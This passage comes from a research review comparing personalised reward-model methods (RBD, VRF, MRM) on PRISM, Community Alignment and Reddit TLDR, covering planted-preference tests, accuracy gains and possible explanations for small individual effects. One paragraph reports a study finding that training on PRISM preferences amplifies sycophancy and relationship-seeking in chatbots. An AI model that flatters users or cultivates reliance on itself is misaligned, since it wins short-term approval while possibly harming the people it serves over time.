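For PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 users and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per user. On one split, the pretrained model was 59.0% accurate and the population head 63.3%. They also report, without a table, that a user's own reward head was about as accurate as a randomly chosen user's on both datasets. The evidence for PRISM is thus more limited than for Community Alignment, where they tried several starting points and a range of penalties and tested on new users.

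These experiments leave open whether user identities helped indirectly. An ordinary logistic head fitted to the same training pairs scored 57.6% on PRISM and 64.9% on Community Alignment, while the population head, which is also a single linear head, scored 63.3% and 70.5%. The penalties are the most likely reason, but fitting the deviations during training may also have kept individual quirks out of the population head. Training RBD with all deviations fixed at zero would show which explanation is right, but Eldagla and colleagues set them to zero only after training.

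The 70.5% is also 3.5 points higher than the main experiment's result on the same 200 annotators. It comes from a separate fit, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. A gap this large between fits would hide any small gain from user terms, unless the models with and without them come from the same fit, as they do in the main experiment.

### Planted preferences

A null result could mean that the data contain no individual differences or that the method cannot detect them. Eldagla and colleagues therefore tested RBD on two kinds of data to which they had added individual preferences.

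In the first test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,200 responses to 60 prompts, covering the high and low ends of ten concepts. Each of 60 simulated users liked some concepts and disliked others, and all of them judged responses from the same pool. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single reward head was 52.2% accurate, compared with 91.1% for a user's own fitted head. Over four runs, a user's own head was more accurate than another user's by an average of 40 points.

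This test was easy in several ways. The simulated users never chose at random, Eldagla and colleagues removed pairs on which a user was nearly indifferent, and each user supplied 240 pairs on average. The users' tastes also seem to have had a very simple structure, because RBD still reached 89.0% with a rank of 1, which forces every user's head to be a multiple of the same vector. So although the test used ten concepts, it mostly required telling apart two groups of users with opposite preferences.

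Predicting choices was also easier than identifying people. Eldagla and colleagues checked whether each user's fitted head was closer to that user's true head than to anyone else's. The check failed for about half of the users, even though RBD did better than LoRe in 10 of 12 paired runs. A model can evidently place a user in the right group without learning much about that user as an individual.

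The second test used the real PRISM embeddings. Eldagla and colleagues picked a direction, removed the existing preference along it from every difference vector, and added an artificial one, so that half of the users preferred responses further along the direction and the other half preferred the opposite. Each user had 15 pairs. Accuracy rose from 53.9% without the added preference to 82.7% with it. A user's own head reached 87.7%, while a global head stayed at 57.3%. Directions for confidence and fluency gave nearly the same results as a random one.

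The weakest added preference was half as long as a typical difference vector. If difference vectors were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their typical extent along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, so the added preference was about 32 times as large. Real embeddings are less even, but the signal is still very large. Making it eight times stronger left accuracy at 82.6%, so recovery had already reached its plateau at the weakest setting. Testing preferences between zero and half a vector length would show how weak a taste RBD can detect, and that is the relevant range for real people.

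The two tests rule out a basic programming error and an inability to represent opposite tastes. They also show that 15 pairs per person can be enough to recover a preference that is strong and shared by many people. Eldagla and colleagues accept that weaker or differently encoded preferences could go undetected. Both tests plant a preference that is a linear function of the embedding, so neither can show whether the embeddings represent what real people disagree about, or whether real people's preferences are linear in the embeddings.

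### Studies that do report individual gains

Lee and colleagues report the clearest gain on PRISM with a method called Variational Reward Factorization (VRF). Like VPL, it uses an encoder to describe a user, but it then turns the description into weights on a reward basis:

1. The encoder converts each of the user's pairs into a normal distribution, with a mean for the apparent taste and a spread for the uncertainty.
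2. Multiplying the distributions gives one distribution for the user. Its spread shrinks as pairs are added, and precise pairs count more than vague ones.
3. Each of the K reward functions has its own distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the user's, the more weight the function gets.
4. The user's reward is the weighted sum of the K functions, with simplex weights.

The training loss also makes the model less confident when the functions disagree. The method divides their average reward difference for a pair by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the weighted variance of those differences. Suppose a user gives equal weight to two functions, and one favours the first response by 3 while the other favours the second by 1. The average difference is 1 and the variance is 4, so the predicted probability that the user prefers the first response falls from 73% to 65%.

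VRF was 61.8% accurate on PRISM, compared with 60.1% for a single reward and 60.8% for PAL. On Reddit TLDR with 150 pairs per training user, it reached 62.9%, compared with 60.9%. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.3 to 0.5 points on PRISM, so the 1.7-point gain over the single reward is unlikely to be due to the random seed.

It is less clear whether knowledge of individual users produced this gain. VRF's lead over PAL on new PRISM users was largest, at 1.9 points, when each user had supplied only one pair. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that VRF makes good use of patterns shared across users. But one comparison reveals little about a person, so the lead may come from a better reward for the average user. Replacing the new loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss lowered accuracy on PRISM to 58.2%, below that of the single reward. Giving each new user another user's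 weights would show how much of the gain depends on individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues ran a similar test by exchanging reward heads.

In all three studies, most of the improvement comes from training on the dataset at all. The table splits each improvement into two steps, in percentage points:

| Dataset and study | From the pretrained model to a single reward | From a single reward to the personalised method |
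|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues (MRM) | +4.9 | +0.5 |
| PRISM, Lee and colleagues (VRF) | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| PRISM, Eldagla and colleagues (RBD) | +4.3 | about 0 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs, Cai and colleagues (MRM) | +5.5 | +1.2 |
| Reddit TLDR, 150 pairs, Lee and colleagues (VRF) | +9.1 | +2.0 |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues (RBD) | +3.0 | −0.1 |

VRF's first step starts from a general language model rather than a reward model. For RBD, the "single reward" is the population head. The MRM figures use MRM's older embeddings, to match those used for the single reward.

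The best evidence of individual taste in Community Alignment is still Movva and colleagues' finding that some annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. Adjusting for this one preference takes far less data than fitting a deviation across eight reward functions.

Even a real difference like this hardly affects overall accuracy, as a rough calculation shows. About 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs, and an average sparse feature is active in one pair in eight, so both conditions hold for about 2% of pairs. If those annotators choose the paragraphs 60% of the time, a model that accounts for their preference predicts 60% of these pairs correctly instead of 40%, which raises overall accuracy by less than half a point.

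People can also judge a personalised chatbot directly. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that, in blind comparisons, people consistently preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM preferences. The paper also reports that this training amplifies traits including sycophancy and relationship-seeking, and warns that these appeal to people in short evaluations but may harm them over months or years. If the training amplifies the same traits for many users, part of their preference is for that shared change rather than for personal fit.

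### Why the user terms may add so little

One possible explanation is that people differ less than these methods assume. The results for annotators with over 200 pairs support this, since more data revealed no individual gain. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the preference for paragraphs is stable enough to appear in both halves of the annotators. Large differences that affect every comparison are unlikely, but small ones that affect only certain comparisons could easily exist.

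Cai and colleagues favour lack of data as the explanation. In their experiments, several personalised methods compared better with a single reward on Reddit TLDR than on PRISM, where each person supplies fewer comparisons. This explanation fits PRISM well but is less convincing for Community Alignment, whose annotators supplied more pairs than the Reddit workers did in these experiments. However, the Reddit workers all did one narrow task, so each choice is informative about the next, while a person's choice between two replies about grief may reveal nothing about their taste in travel advice. So 225 pairs on varied topics could reveal much less about a person's preferences than 150 pairs of summaries.

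The embeddings might also be unsuitable. Skywork was trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues argued that features learned this way cannot capture how users differ. VRF's larger gain on PRISM fits this explanation, since VRF fine-tunes the network along with the reward functions. However, LoRe gained nothing in the same experiments with the same fine-tuned network. VRF is also less accurate than the single reward that Cai and colleagues trained to 64.4% accuracy on frozen Skywork embeddings. The two studies used different splits, but a stronger network may currently help more than personalising a weak one.

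A linear reward may miss tastes such as an ideal length, or a preference that depends on the topic. But non-linearity alone has not helped much. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that VPL only matched a single reward and PAL scored 2.9 points lower. Lee and colleagues found that VPL scored 0.9 points below a single reward and PAL scored 0.7 points above it.

Most plausibly, individual differences are weak and the annotators' choices cover too many subjects to reveal them. The existing experiments cannot separate these two explanations because they change the network, the method and the data at the same time. Running RBD with several sets of embeddings on the same 200 annotators would at least isolate the effect of the embeddings. Asking annotators some questions twice would show how much of their disagreement is lasting, and so how much any personalised model could predict.

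RBD's results come from one network and two datasets, and nobody seems to have replicated them. A replication would be cheap, since Eldagla and colleagues have released their code and spent less than $15 on GPUs. They fitted each model to Community Alignment in about three minutes on a CPU.
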